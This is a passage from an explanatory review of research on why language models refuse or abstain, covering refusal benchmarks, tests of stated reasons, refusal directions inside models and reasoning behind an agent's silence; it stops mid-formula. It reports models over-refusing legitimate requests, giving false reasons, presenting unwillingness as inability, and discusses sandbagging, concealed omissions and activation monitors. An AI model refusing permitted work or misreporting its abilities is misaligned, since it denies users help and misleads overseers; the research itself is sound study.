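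Some models were much better at noticing a flaw than at naming it. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, partly because it declined so readily that it also refused more than 60% of the answerable ones. It named the right flaw only 54% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet did best, naming the right flaw for 73% of the questions it should have declined. On a harder version with several documents per question, its score fell to 36%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 47%. These models were available in 2025, and current ones may do considerably better.

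The models' most common mistake was to give missing information as the reason when the flaw was something else. On the single-passage version, 25% of their predictions used the code for missing information, although the six flaws were about equally common and so at most a sixth should have. Suppose, for illustration, that a model uses this code in 90% of the cases where information really is missing and in 25% of the cases with each of the other five flaws. Then the code is correct only 0.9/(0.9 + 5 × 0.25), or 42%, of the times the model uses it, so a user who responds by supplying more documents will usually be fixing the wrong problem.

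Even when the code names a real flaw in the passage, that flaw may not be why the model declined. The model may have declined because something about the passage looked wrong, then picked the code that fit best. To check, an evaluator would have to fix the named flaw and ask again.

### Refusals that weigh the reasons and ignore them

Some replies discuss the arguments for and against helping before they decline, but the discussion may not have led to the decision. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) provides evidence of this from 1,290 generated requests for help in getting around a rule, such as a housing policy that discriminates against families. In most of them, the rule did not deserve to be obeyed, because the authority behind it was illegitimate, its content was indefensible, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. A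 control group of requests concerned rules that were just and properly applied.

The researchers gave the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families. For the rules that did not deserve obedience, the models gave usable help 24.6% of the time. The rest of the time, they declined outright or offered sympathy, general information or official complaint channels instead. For the just rules, they helped 4.2% of the time.

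The models may have refused many of the requests because they were dangerous in some other way, such as needing hacking skills. But when Pattison and colleagues looked only at requests without this problem, the models still declined 59.6%. They helped with the other 40%, compared with about 7% for just rules of the same kind. So the models took some account of whether a rule was just, despite what the paper's title might suggest, but far less than Pattison and colleagues think they should.

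The more interesting result for interpreting refusals is what the replies discussed. A language model judged whether each reply examined the reasons why the rule might not deserve obedience. It found such a discussion in 57.5% of all replies about these rules and in 56.5% of the refusals. From these figures one can work out how often the models helped in each case:

| Did the reply examine whether the rule deserved obedience? | Share of replies | Share of these that helped |
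|---|---|---|
| Yes | 57.5% | 26% |
| No | 42.5% | 23% |

A reply that examined the rule was hardly more likely to help than one that ignored it. Pattison and colleagues conclude that the models' refusals are decoupled from their ability to reason about rules. The numbers fit that conclusion, but the measure has problems. A reply counted as examining the rule even if it concluded that the rule was fine, in which case declining would follow from the discussion. The judge also found such discussions more often than two human reviewers did, so 57.5% is probably too high. The table also combines models that behave very differently. Grok 4 helped with 58% of the requests about undeserving rules, compared with about 8% to 11% for the GPT-5.4 models, but it also helped with 33.5% of the requests about just rules.

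The just and unjust rules also appeared in different scenarios, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rule's justice. A stricter test would use two versions of the same request that differ only in the fact that makes the rule unjust. If a model refused both versions, even though its response discussed that fact at length, the discussion would not have determined whether it refused.

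### Changing what the reason refers to

The basic way to test a model's stated reason for refusing is to change what the reason refers to and see whether the model still refuses. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few papers to apply this method to refusals. It studied whether a model could learn to report that its refusal depended on who the user was, for example a fiction writer or a kindergarten teacher.

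The researchers give the model a request with a description of the user's role, and record whether it refuses. They then repeat the request without the role and record the result. The two results determine the correct answer to the question "If the role were removed, how would the response change?" The researchers train the model to give that answer, while penalising any change in how it responds to the requests themselves.

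The penalty does not prevent every change. Suppose the original model refused a kindergarten teacher but complied when no role was given, and after training it complied in both cases. The explanation it learned, that removing the role would change the response, would then be out of date. When the old and new explanations differed like this, the trained model's explanation matched its new behaviour 63% of the time. It therefore seems to have learned something about its own behaviour rather than only memorising the training answers.

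The result is encouraging but modest. The same method reached 79% and 82% on two tasks about whether a model changes its answer to please the user. Guo and colleagues point out that refusals are harder because refusal has to be judged from free text. The evaluator also has to know which feature to ask about, and a person who receives an unexpected refusal usually doesn't know whether their stated role, the topic or a single word caused it. Most models people use have not had this training, and the researchers cite earlier work showing that models do not reliably explain themselves without it.

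The nearest related experiment concerns a different kind of rejection. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, gave models a question and several short profiles of films or people. Each model picked one profile and explained what was missing from one it had ruled out. Rastogi then added the missing fact to that profile and asked again. For comparison, he added an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead.

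In one case, Llama 3.1 8B ruled out the film *The Hole in the Wall* because its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence about the director dying in 2010, the model switched to that film and cited the new sentence. An irrelevant sentence did not change its choice. (The added sentence was untrue, but that didn't matter, since the complaint was only that the profile lacked the information.)

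When three models chose among four profiles, the missing fact changed the choice and the irrelevant sentence did not about 3.6 times as often as the reverse. But the difference was not statistically significant for three other models, or for the original three when they chose among six profiles. The strongest result was that an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when added to the profile the model had criticised than when added to another. An evaluator who added the missing fact and saw the choice change might therefore credit the fact when any added text would have had some effect.

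In a pilot, Rastogi also found that about 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the fact that the model called missing. Anyone who has the text that the model received can reject such a reason without running an experiment.

The method should also work for refusals that cite something missing. If a model declines to assess a contract because it has not seen the appendix, an evaluator can supply the appendix in one session and an unrelated document of the same length in another. Ethical reasons are harder to test. If a model declines to explain how a lock works because the explanation could help burglars, the evaluator could ask about a lock that nobody has used for two centuries, but this changes the subject as well as the danger. *Walk the Talk?* (2025), which tests explanations of ordinary answers, uses a language model to change or remove one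 concept in a question while keeping the rest the same, and requires that model to report whether the edited question is still coherent. Tests of refusals would need a similar check, since a request without its stated purpose may read like a different request.

### Predicting a refusal

If models know what makes them refuse, they should be able to predict when they will refuse. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, then made the same requests in new conversations. The requests ranged from safe to clearly harmful, and each came in three wordings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted its behaviour correctly 95.7% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 88.9% for GPT-5.2 and 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B.

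These figures are less impressive than they look, because most of the requests were easy to predict. Accuracy was between 56% and 79% on the hard cases, which were requests that a model refused in some wordings but not in others. If a model refuses a request in one of three wordings, always predicting "comply" would be right 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 scored 66% on such requests, no better than that simple rule. Sonnet 4.5 did somewhat better, at 78%.

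Using only three wordings also undermines one of Gondil's conclusions. He found that almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and took this as a sign that models are rarely undecided. But with three attempts, the only possible rates are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%, so even a request that a model refuses half the time would almost always fall outside that range.

Even a perfect prediction would not show that a model knew why it refused. Like a person, it could predict that it would refuse to help with a bomb just from knowing that AI systems usually refuse such requests. Asking each model to predict the refusals of the other three would help show how much of its accuracy comes from this general knowledge.

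### "Will not" or "cannot"

When a model refuses by saying it can't do a task, that reason is the easiest to refute, because one success is enough. Proving that the model can't do the task is harder, because a different wording or another attempt might still work.

Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, describes the problem with a simple formula. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training that shifts a model towards responses people prefer.) Let *A* be the pressure on the model not to answer and *C* its competence at the task. The underlying tendency to refuse is

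$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(A - C)}}$$

where β determines how sharply the tendency rises. Lee uses the formula only to describe behaviour, not as an account of the model's internal workings. But it shows clearly why a refusal is ambiguous. With β = 1, a model with *A* = 5 and *C* = 3 has an 88% tendency to refuse, and so does a model with *A* = 2 and *C* = 0. The competent model is under strong pressure and the incompetent one under little, but they refuse equally often. To separate them, an evaluator has to change one quantity while keeping the other as constant as possible.

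Four tests try to do this:

| Test | What the evaluator does | What a successful answer suggests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched request | Changes one detail that should not affect the difficulty | The detail, not the difficulty, caused the refusal | The detail may also affect what the model knows |
| Nearby task | Requests something else that needs the same ability | The model has the ability | The other task may be easier |
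| Paraphrase | Rewords the request but keeps its meaning | The original wording caused the refusal | New wording can change the tone or apparent purpose |
| Repeated independent sessions | Makes the same request in many new conversations | The model can do the task but does not always do it | A rare success takes many attempts to find |

Suppose a model declines to assess its own developer's privacy policy, saying it "lacks access to internal documents". An evaluator could change the company's name and leave the rest of the policy the same. If the model now assesses the policy, it did not need internal documents. The evaluator could also keep the original name and remove every mention of the model's connection to the company, which would help show whether the name or the connection mattered.

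Lee's own evidence is an 86-turn conversation in Korean with an unnamed commercial model in December 2025. The model analysed other companies and markets in detail, but when Lee asked about its provider, it repeatedly claimed to lack the function or the internal documents. Lee calls this *learned incapacity*, meaning that a model can do a task but has learned not to do it in certain areas and to present this as inability.

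Lee considers several other explanations. A filter that reacts to particular words seems unlikely because the model also refused paraphrased and indirect versions. A real lack of information would not explain why the model needed internal documents for one company and not for others. Caution about legal liability fits the behaviour fairly well, and Lee accepts that it could be the underlying cause.

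The comparison between companies is a good idea, but the tasks were not closely matched. The main example of the model's ability is an analysis of whether a recruitment startup could succeed in South Korea. The questions it refused included whether it was steering users towards a paid service and whether its provider had forbidden it to criticise the company. A model might well be able to analyse a market yet have no way of knowing its provider's hidden instructions. A better test would have been to ask the model for the same market analysis of its provider and of a competitor.

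When Lee pressed the model about its contradictions, it often agreed with him, and at one point it called the difference in treatment "an obvious inconsistency". Its agreement is weak evidence, because models tend to agree with persistent users. Lee also chose conversations that contained the pattern he wanted to study, and he acknowledges that a single case cannot show how common the behaviour is or what causes it.

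The order of the questions also makes the refusals hard to interpret. Most replies in roughly the first 30 turns were ordinary answers, and refusals became more frequent later, as questions about the provider accumulated. The later refusals may have been due to the topic or to the earlier refusals. A language model generates each reply from everything that precedes it in the conversation, so one refusal can make the next more likely.

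*A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models* (Gupta, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. It examines the opposite problem, in which models answer when they should ask for clarification or decline. Gupta gave four models 400 prompts that were underspecified, ambiguous, contradictory or nonsensical, each under two sets of instructions, for 3,200 responses in total. The models answered inappropriately between 58.0% and 98.8% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to be the exception, with a run of refusals on ambiguous prompts that no other model produced.

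Haiku's run of refusals turned out to be an artefact of sending the prompts one after another in the same conversation, rather than evidence of unusual caution about ambiguity. Gupta discovered this by repeating the study with a new session for every prompt and three runs of each, though the models still answered too readily. The wording of the individual refusals would not have revealed the effect. Lee's conversation could contain the same effect, and only new sessions with the questions in a different order would show how much of the pattern remains.

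Testers also need many independent sessions. If a model refuses three times out of three, its true refusal rate could easily be much lower than 100%. A model that refuses only 37% of the time would refuse three times in a row about one time in twenty. For twenty refusals in a row to be equally likely, the model would have to refuse 86% of the time. Testers also need to repeat each paraphrase. In Gondil's study, GPT-5.2 behaved consistently across wordings for only 75% of requests, so a success after one change of wording may reflect ordinary variation.

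### Deliberate underperformance

These tests count a failed attempt as at least some evidence that the model lacks the ability. That would be a mistake if the model was deliberately doing worse than it could, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Sandbagging worries evaluators because a safety test could miss a dangerous ability. It is harder to spot than a refusal because a deliberately wrong answer looks like an ordinary error.

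In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute (2025) warn against inferring too quickly that a model underperforms of its own accord. They distinguish a model's *capability*, what it is able to do, from its *propensity*, what it tends to do without instructions. In a well-known sandbagging experiment, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did. This shows that a model can underperform selectively, but not that models tend to do so without being told, since following an instruction is a simpler explanation.

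The title refers to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers reported striking examples, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" at the sight of a swan, but often failed to check how frequently such combinations would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, he found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted many of the signs. Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on AI systems that supposedly hide their aims or abilities, including reliance on anecdotes and a lack of control conditions. Their criticism also applies to Lee's conversation, since Lee supplied much of the interpretation that the model then accepted.

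Loose language makes refusals harder to interpret. Philosophy of Computing's *Blind Refusal*, a newsletter article by members of the team behind the study of unjust rules, says that ChatGPT "sandbags" when users ask for help with such rules. In the study, the GPT models usually declined or offered something else. An open refusal hides very little, and the study did not test whether the models were hiding an ability, as "sandbags" implies.

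Summerfield and colleagues also give an example in which researchers may have read too much into something a model left out. A model acting for a fictional electric car company was told to write positive comments about the company's research. It then learned of an audit of the company and was asked to report any unethical requests. It did not mention the comments, and the researchers called this spontaneous deception. But the model may not have classed the request as unethical. Researchers could test this by showing the same model the request in a new session, without the audit, and asking whether it is unethical. If the model usually answers no, there is little reason to think it was concealing anything.

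## What the inside of a language model shows about why it refused

An outside tester has to infer why a model refused by changing the request and observing how the model's behaviour changes. Researchers with a copy of the model's parameters can also measure its internal state while it processes the request. From these measurements, they can tell quite accurately that a model is about to decline, but they can tell much less about why. Studies have reached different conclusions about how much a safety refusal and an "I don't know" have in common inside the model.

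### Directions, probes and steering

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. At each layer, its internal state for each piece of text is a list of several thousand numbers, called *activations*. Researchers usually take the list for the last piece of the prompt, before the model has written any of its reply. An *activation direction* for refusal is the average list for prompts the model refuses minus the average list for similar prompts it answers:

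$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{refused}} - \bar{x}_{\text{answered}}$$

Suppose each list had only two numbers. If refused prompts averaged (4, 2) and answered prompts averaged (1, 1), the direction would be (3, 1), so an upcoming refusal would show up mainly in the first number.

Researchers compare two directions using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If safety refusals gave the direction (3, 1) and abstentions gave (1, 3), the similarity would be 6/10, or 0.6. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero. A similarity of 0.2 may therefore be more than coincidence, though it is far below the 1 that a shared direction would give.

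A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a property from the activations, such as whether the model will refuse. *Steering* means adding a direction to the activations, or subtracting it from them, while the model runs. A probe can show that the activations contain the information, and steering tests whether changing it affects the model's behavior.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied these methods to safety refusals. In each chat model they studied, a single direction was necessary for refusing harmful requests and sufficient to make the model refuse harmless ones. The study covered only safety refusals, so it left open whether an "I don't know" response depends on the same direction.

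The harmful and harmless prompts also came from separate collections. If one collection contains blunt commands and the other polite questions, the subtraction captures that difference in phrasing as well as refusal.

### Four versions of the same request

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, tried to remove such differences by writing prompts in matched sets of four. Their instructions for generating the prompts include this example, in which every question begins "How can I find the phone number for":

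| | Prompt to decline | Matched prompt to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | the character Zane Carter from the novel *The Lost City*? | the Library of Congress? |
| Safety | Sarah Johnson, who lives in my apartment building? | my apartment building's management office? |

The researchers studied three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and a version of each that they had trained further on both types of refusal. They kept the 213 sets, out of 269, in which all six models declined both prompts in the left column and answered both in the right. The results therefore cover clear cases, not the borderline requests that puzzle users most.

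For each model, Son and colleagues computed one direction for knowledge refusals and another for safety refusals. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79. They also trained a probe on each type of refusal and tested it on the other. The table gives results for the three original models and two newer ones added as a check. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

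| Model | Similarity of the two directions | Safety probe tested on knowledge refusals | Knowledge probe tested on safety refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.79 | 84.7% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.79 | 80.5% | 58.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.71 | 85.9% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.78 | 83.6% | 58.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 84.1% | 60.8% |

Across the six main models, the safety probe scored 80% to 86% on knowledge refusals, about as well as it did on safety refusals. The knowledge probe was right about 95% of the time on knowledge refusals but only 58% to 63% of the time on safety refusals.

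Son and colleagues conclude that safety refusals rely mostly on a shared refusal signal, while knowledge refusals also involve something specific to them. This is plausible because an invented name is an easy clue, and a probe that relies on that clue has little evidence to use when the name is real.

But a probe learns a cut-off as well as a direction, and the cut-off alone could produce the same asymmetry. Suppose both types of refusal use the same direction, along which answered prompts score about 0, safety refusals about 2 and knowledge refusals about 6. A probe trained on safety refusals would put its cut-off near 1 and detect both types, while one trained on knowledge refusals would put it near 3 and miss every safety refusal. The asymmetry might therefore partly reflect a difference in signal strength between the two types. A measure that ignores the cut-off would help separate the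 two explanations.

The high similarity between the directions also calls for some caution. Son and colleagues considered whether it came from the prompts' shared wording. They reasoned that if it did, the two answered prompts in a set would be at least as similar to each other as the two refused ones. The answered prompts were more similar in every model and at every layer. Son and colleagues treat this result as ruling out the wording explanation, although it is what that explanation predicts.

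The subtraction is a better safeguard because it cancels the wording a refused prompt shares with its answered partner, but any difference that appears in both pairs remains. In the phone number example, both refused prompts name a person and both answered prompts name an institution. The instructions recommended public institutions for the answerable prompts of both types, so part of the shared direction could reflect the difference between individuals and public bodies. A separate set of 125 examples, derived from another benchmark, gave a similarity of 0.76 in the one model the researchers tested, which is some reassurance that the result doesn't depend on one set of prompts.

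### Whether the model commits first and specifies later

Son and colleagues call their account *commit-then-specify*. The two directions are most alike between a quarter and halfway through the layers, which they interpret as the model committing to decline. The grounds for declining then become explicit in the last layers. If this is right, an engineer can tell from the early and middle layers that the model will decline, but has to look near the end to learn more about why.

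The evidence for the second step comes from removing the part that the directions for knowledge refusals and safety refusals share. The researchers took what was left of the knowledge-refusal direction at the final layer and measured how strongly it appeared at each earlier layer. It was close to zero through most of the model, then rose for knowledge refusals and fell for safety refusals.

The calculation itself produces some of this split. The common part lies exactly halfway between the two directions, so the two remainders must point in opposite directions, and the final layer must show a split. The small size of the split in earlier layers is the informative result. When the researchers repeated the measurement with remainders from other layers, the split was still largest towards the end.

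They also identified which words each final-layer direction makes more likely. The common direction favoured "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two directions separated words on the knowledge side, such as "presently" and "based", from words on the safety side, such as "illegal" and "privacy".

This suggests another reading of the late signals. The last layers prepare the next word, so they may show which reason the model is about to give, and the reasons in refusal text are often unreliable. The model must also have detected something about the request, such as an unfamiliar name or a private person's phone number, before it could commit to declining, so some trace of the cause should exist early on. Son and colleagues' own results fit this, since the gap between the two probes already appears in the early layers.

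Another of their tests most directly addresses whether internal measurements can separate causes of refusal. They trained one probe to tell refused prompts from answered ones and another to tell knowledge refusals from safety refusals. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random pair of prompts in the right order, which would happen about 50% of the time by chance. The first probe beat chance by about 45 percentage points and the second by only about 11. The first did clearly better at every layer, including the last ones, where the reason for a refusal should be easiest to read.

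### Why other studies find less overlap

Lim and colleagues, who distinguish abstention from refusal, built their abstention direction from three kinds of unanswerable question: questions that lacked evidence, maths problems with no solution, and questions with a false premise. The similarities between the directions for the three kinds ranged from 0.24 to 0.57. Their main shared component accounted for 55% to 67% of the total, compared with 33% if the directions had been unrelated. Adding this component to three models made them abstain on 88% to 93% of ordinary trivia questions they had previously answered.

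The shared abstention direction had a similarity of 0.25 to 0.68 with the direction for safety refusals. Between 87% and 96% of replies produced by the abstention direction cited a reason such as missing information or a false premise, while at least 96% of those produced by the safety direction used the language of a safety refusal.

One of the trivia questions asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, and the answer is Cleopatra. When the researchers added the abstention direction to Llama 3.1, it replied that there was no record of any such person. When they added the safety direction to Gemma 3, it declined, saying that the question called for sexually suggestive content. Both reasons are false, and the researchers know that the directions they added made the models decline. A model can evidently give a reason that fits its internal state whether or not that reason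 is true of the request.

Lim and colleagues also found that the two behaviours are not independent. Steering a model can weaken its safety refusals even when the steering direction was computed only from harmless questions.

In *Two Refusals or One?* (2026), Aaliyan found almost no overlap between the safety and abstention directions in Llama 3.1 8B. Their similarity averaged 0.05 across the layers and never exceeded 0.18. Intervening on the safety direction strongly affected safety refusals, but the abstention rate only went from 82% to 88%, a change that could be due to chance. Aaliyan concludes that the two behaviours do not depend on the same dominant direction.

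Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, added ambiguous questions to the comparison. Like Son and colleagues, they used matched pairs. A pair for missing knowledge might be a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and one about who wrote an invented novel. A pair for ambiguity might be a question about when the 2006 film *Casino Royale* came out and the same question without the year. In the small model Qwen3 4B, the directions for missing knowledge and safety had a similarity of 0.19, those for missing knowledge and ambiguity 0.16, and those for ambiguity and safety 0.09.

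| Study | Models | Prompts | Similarity of knowledge and safety directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Six versions of three models, 7 to 9 billion parameters | Sets of four on the same topic | 0.70 to 0.79 |
| Lim and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B, Gemma 3 12B | Three benchmarks for abstention, two unrelated datasets for safety | 0.25 to 0.68 |
| Itai and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | Matched pairs, on different topics for each cause | 0.19 |
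| Aaliyan | Llama 3.1 8B | Contrasting pairs for each behaviour | 0.05 on average, 0.18 at most |

The choice of model cannot explain most of this variation. For Gemma 2 9B, Son and colleagues got 0.71, while Aaliyan got 0.12. The model does matter somewhat, since Lim and colleagues' highest figure, 0.68, comes from Gemma 3 12B, for which Son and colleagues found a similar 0.72.

The choice of layer explains some of the gap, because Son and colleagues report the layer where the similarity peaks. But Aaliyan looked at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and the peak was only 0.18.

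The prompts probably account for more. Itai and colleagues found that directions computed from matched pairs of prompts changed the models' behaviour more than directions computed from separately sourced prompts, so the data affect which direction researchers find. Lim and colleagues warn that their safety direction may reflect differences in topic and dataset as well as refusal. Those differences would tend to make it look less like the abstention direction.

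Itai and colleagues also matched the prompts within each pair but found low similarity, so matching alone is not enough to produce a high one. Their knowledge prompts were trivia questions and their safety prompts were instructions to carry out a task, so the two directions came from different subject matter. Son and colleagues used the same subjects for both, which removes this irrelevant difference but may make the directions similar for another irrelevant reason, such as a shared contrast between people and institutions. A fair comparison would run all four sets of prompts through one model and compare the directions at the same layers.

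The disagreement may also be smaller than the figures suggest, because directions that look different can have similar effects. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found several distinct directions related to refusal. Steering along any of them made the model refuse more, to a similar degree. The directions differed mostly in how they made the model refuse, such as by citing a policy, asking for missing context or deflecting the question. The degree of similarity between directions therefore doesn't prove whether two refusals have separate mechanisms or the same cause.

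### "Can't answer" as the default

All of these directions are averages over many prompts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) instead traced individual replies by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They built a more readable stand-in for the model from 30 million *features*, units that each tend to respond to a recognisable concept. They mapped which features activated or suppressed others, then tested their explanations by changing those features in the original model.

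When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and replied that it could find no record of him. They traced this reply to a group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default whenever a person asks the chatbot something. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened this group in Batkin's case. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the group, and the model replied "Basketball".

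The interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a sport more or less at random. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, it sometimes responded with words such as "Underspecified".

If declining is the default, something that did not happen partly explains this kind of abstention. The model declined to name Batkin's sport because no feature for a known person suppressed the "can't answer" group. The puzzle of omissions therefore recurs inside the model, and the method is poorly suited to it. On a different prompt, Lindsey and colleagues wanted to know why a refusal had not started sooner, but they could not tell from their map. They describe this as a general weakness of the approach, which can trace the effects of active features but has trouble explaining why other features stayed inactive.

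The default can also fail. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to weakly activate the "known answer" features and suppress the "can't answer" group, even though the model did not have the answer. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study, it declined. The mechanism therefore responds partly to whether a name is familiar, so a user who takes "I don't know" as a judgement about the specific fact reads too much into it.

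Safety refusals in the same model began with different features. In one case, the model declined to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. In general, features for particular dangers fed into broader "harmful request" features, which led to refusal. The grounds for refusing therefore come before the decision, the reverse of the order in commit-then-specify. The two accounts could both be right if the early layers detect the danger, the middle layers produce the decision to refuse, and the last layers determine the wording.

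These traces come closer than the average directions to explaining a particular non-response, but they are incomplete. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tested, and they chose their examples from those successes. Some interventions also failed. For example, activating the "unknown name" features for Michael Jordan was not enough to make the model decline. Many of the other effects appeared only when the researchers changed features by much more than they normally vary.

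### Information that a model does not use

A model can contain information that has little effect on its decision. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* tested models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on maths and coding problems that have no solution. A single direction in the models' activations separated the impossible problems from the solvable ones before the models started to reply, yet they often went on to answer the impossible ones. The forum post *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* reports that Llama 3.1 8B has separate representations of whether a question has an answer and of its own tendency to abstain.

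A probe can correctly detect that a request is impossible without explaining much about why the model declined it. Suppose a probe detects impossibility in 95% of the cases where a model declines, but also in 90% of the cases where the model answers anyway. The detection would then barely distinguish refusals from answers. In Aaliyan's study, a probe distinguished the epistemic prompts perfectly, but removing the corresponding direction had only a weak effect on behaviour.

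Steering is a better test of cause, but it shows what a direction can do when researchers intervene on it, which may not be what happened in a particular refusal. In the study of impossible problems, steering along the direction for recognising them changed how the models responded. The information could evidently affect their behaviour, though it often didn't on its own. To explain one refusal, a researcher would need to show that the signal was present for that request and that the model would have answered without it.

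### Translating activations into text

Directions and probes can detect only what researchers already thought to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended method. One language model turns a list of activations into a written description, and a second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. The researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. Applied to a refusal, the method could in principle reveal a cause that nobody had built a probe for.

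This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so a description may be plausible but wrong, just like a model's stated reason. The researchers found that the descriptions still became more informative during training. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, some of them indicated that the model believed it was being tested, although it had not said so. The team backed up such findings with other methods, and it would be sensible to do the same for refusals.

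Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that models' output and written reasoning may reveal less as the models grow more capable, because they do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found, for example, that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations.

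Most people who receive a refusal cannot use these methods because commercial chatbots don't give users access to the model's activations. The four studies that compared abstention with safety refusal all used models with published weights and at most 12 billion parameters, and they mostly looked at single requests. Their findings may not apply to the largest models or to refusals that build up over a long conversation. Even a developer with full access has no activations to measure if a separate filter stopped the request before it reached the model.

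## Whether an agent's written reasoning explains its decision to do nothing

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and people can read it without access to the model's activations. This reasoning could be especially useful when an agent decides to do nothing, because there may be no other output to examine. But it explains the decision only if it is faithful, that is, if it reflects the computation that led to the silence. Mendi and Bent tested this with assistants that follow a group conversation and choose when to speak. They found that the reasoning has a modest influence on the choice, and that asking a model to reason changes how often it stays silent.

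### Deciding when to speak

*When2Speak* (Nama, Mendi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an assistant speaks at the right points in group conversations generated by language models. At each decision point, the assistant receives the conversation so far and outputs a single symbol meaning "speak" or "stay silent". In some versions, it writes its reasoning first. It should speak if, for instance, the group has just agreed on a wrong deadline, but speaking is right at only about 13% of the decision points.

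Earlier research on faithful reasoning mostly used questions that a model always answers. An agent helping a group usually stays silent, so a method for predicting its decisions can look accurate by predicting silence every time. The two possible mistakes also differ in harm, since an interruption annoys the group, while a missed correction may leave it with the wrong deadline. Silence has no content to compare with the reasoning. It fits a written conclusion that the group needs no help, but it would fit any other reason for staying quiet equally well.

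### Better decisions or readable reasoning

Mendi and Bent mainly used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that can run with or without written reasoning. They scored it by *macro-F1*, the average of its F1 scores for speaking and for silence, which counts the two equally even though silence is far more common. The F1 score for an action is twice the number of times the model chose it correctly, divided by the sum of the times it chose the action and the times it should have.

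The published error rates match a test of 400 moments, 38 of which called for speaking. That gives these counts:

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Spoke when it should have (of 38) | Spoke when it should not have (of 362) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, without reasoning | 37 | 358 | 0.096 |
| Original, with reasoning | 16 | 84 | 0.536 |
| Trained classifier, without reasoning | 35 | 100 | 0.620 |
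| Trained classifier, with reasoning | 29 | 226 | 0.367 |
| Always silent (for comparison) | 0 | 0 | 0.475 |

Without reasoning, the original model spoke almost every time. With reasoning, it was more selective but missed 22 of the 38 moments when it should have spoken. It spoke 100 times and was right 16 times, so its F1 for speaking was 0.23. Its F1 for silence was 0.84, and the average of the two is 0.536.

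The classifier, which Mendi and Bent trained to output only the decision, missed 3 of the 38. But it gives no reasoning to inspect, and its score fell sharply when they made it reason. They call this a trade-off between capability and auditability. The larger Qwen3-30B showed the same pattern, with a trained classifier scoring 0.713 without reasoning and 0.562 with it.

The reasoning version is poor at deciding whether to speak. When it stayed silent, it was right 278 times out of 300, or 93%, but an assistant that never spoke would have been right 90.5% of the time. The comparison with the classifier is also uneven, because the classifier was trained on labelled examples and the original model was not. The trade-off therefore depends on whether similar training could improve the reasoning version.

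Even the original model's tendency to speak may depend on the prompt. Mendi and Bent told the model to act as a facilitator and decide whether to intervene. Nama and colleagues told the same model to contribute when appropriate but to "exercise restraint", and it stayed silent every time.

### Why training did not close the gap

Mendi and Bent first tried fine-tuning that keeps the reasoning. They collected reasoning the model had written and trained the model only on the decision that followed. To avoid teaching it to invent reasons for a known answer, they used only cases where it had already decided correctly. About 99% of the time, the model still wrote out its reasoning, but it learned nothing about the cases it got wrong.

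The model's score fell to 0.357 when half the training examples called for speaking. Mendi and Bent attribute the drop to these examples making the model speak too readily. That is plausible, but the score also fell, to 0.455, when the training examples had the same share of speaking moments as the test.

They then tried reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each case several times and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. Their method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others for the same case:

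$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

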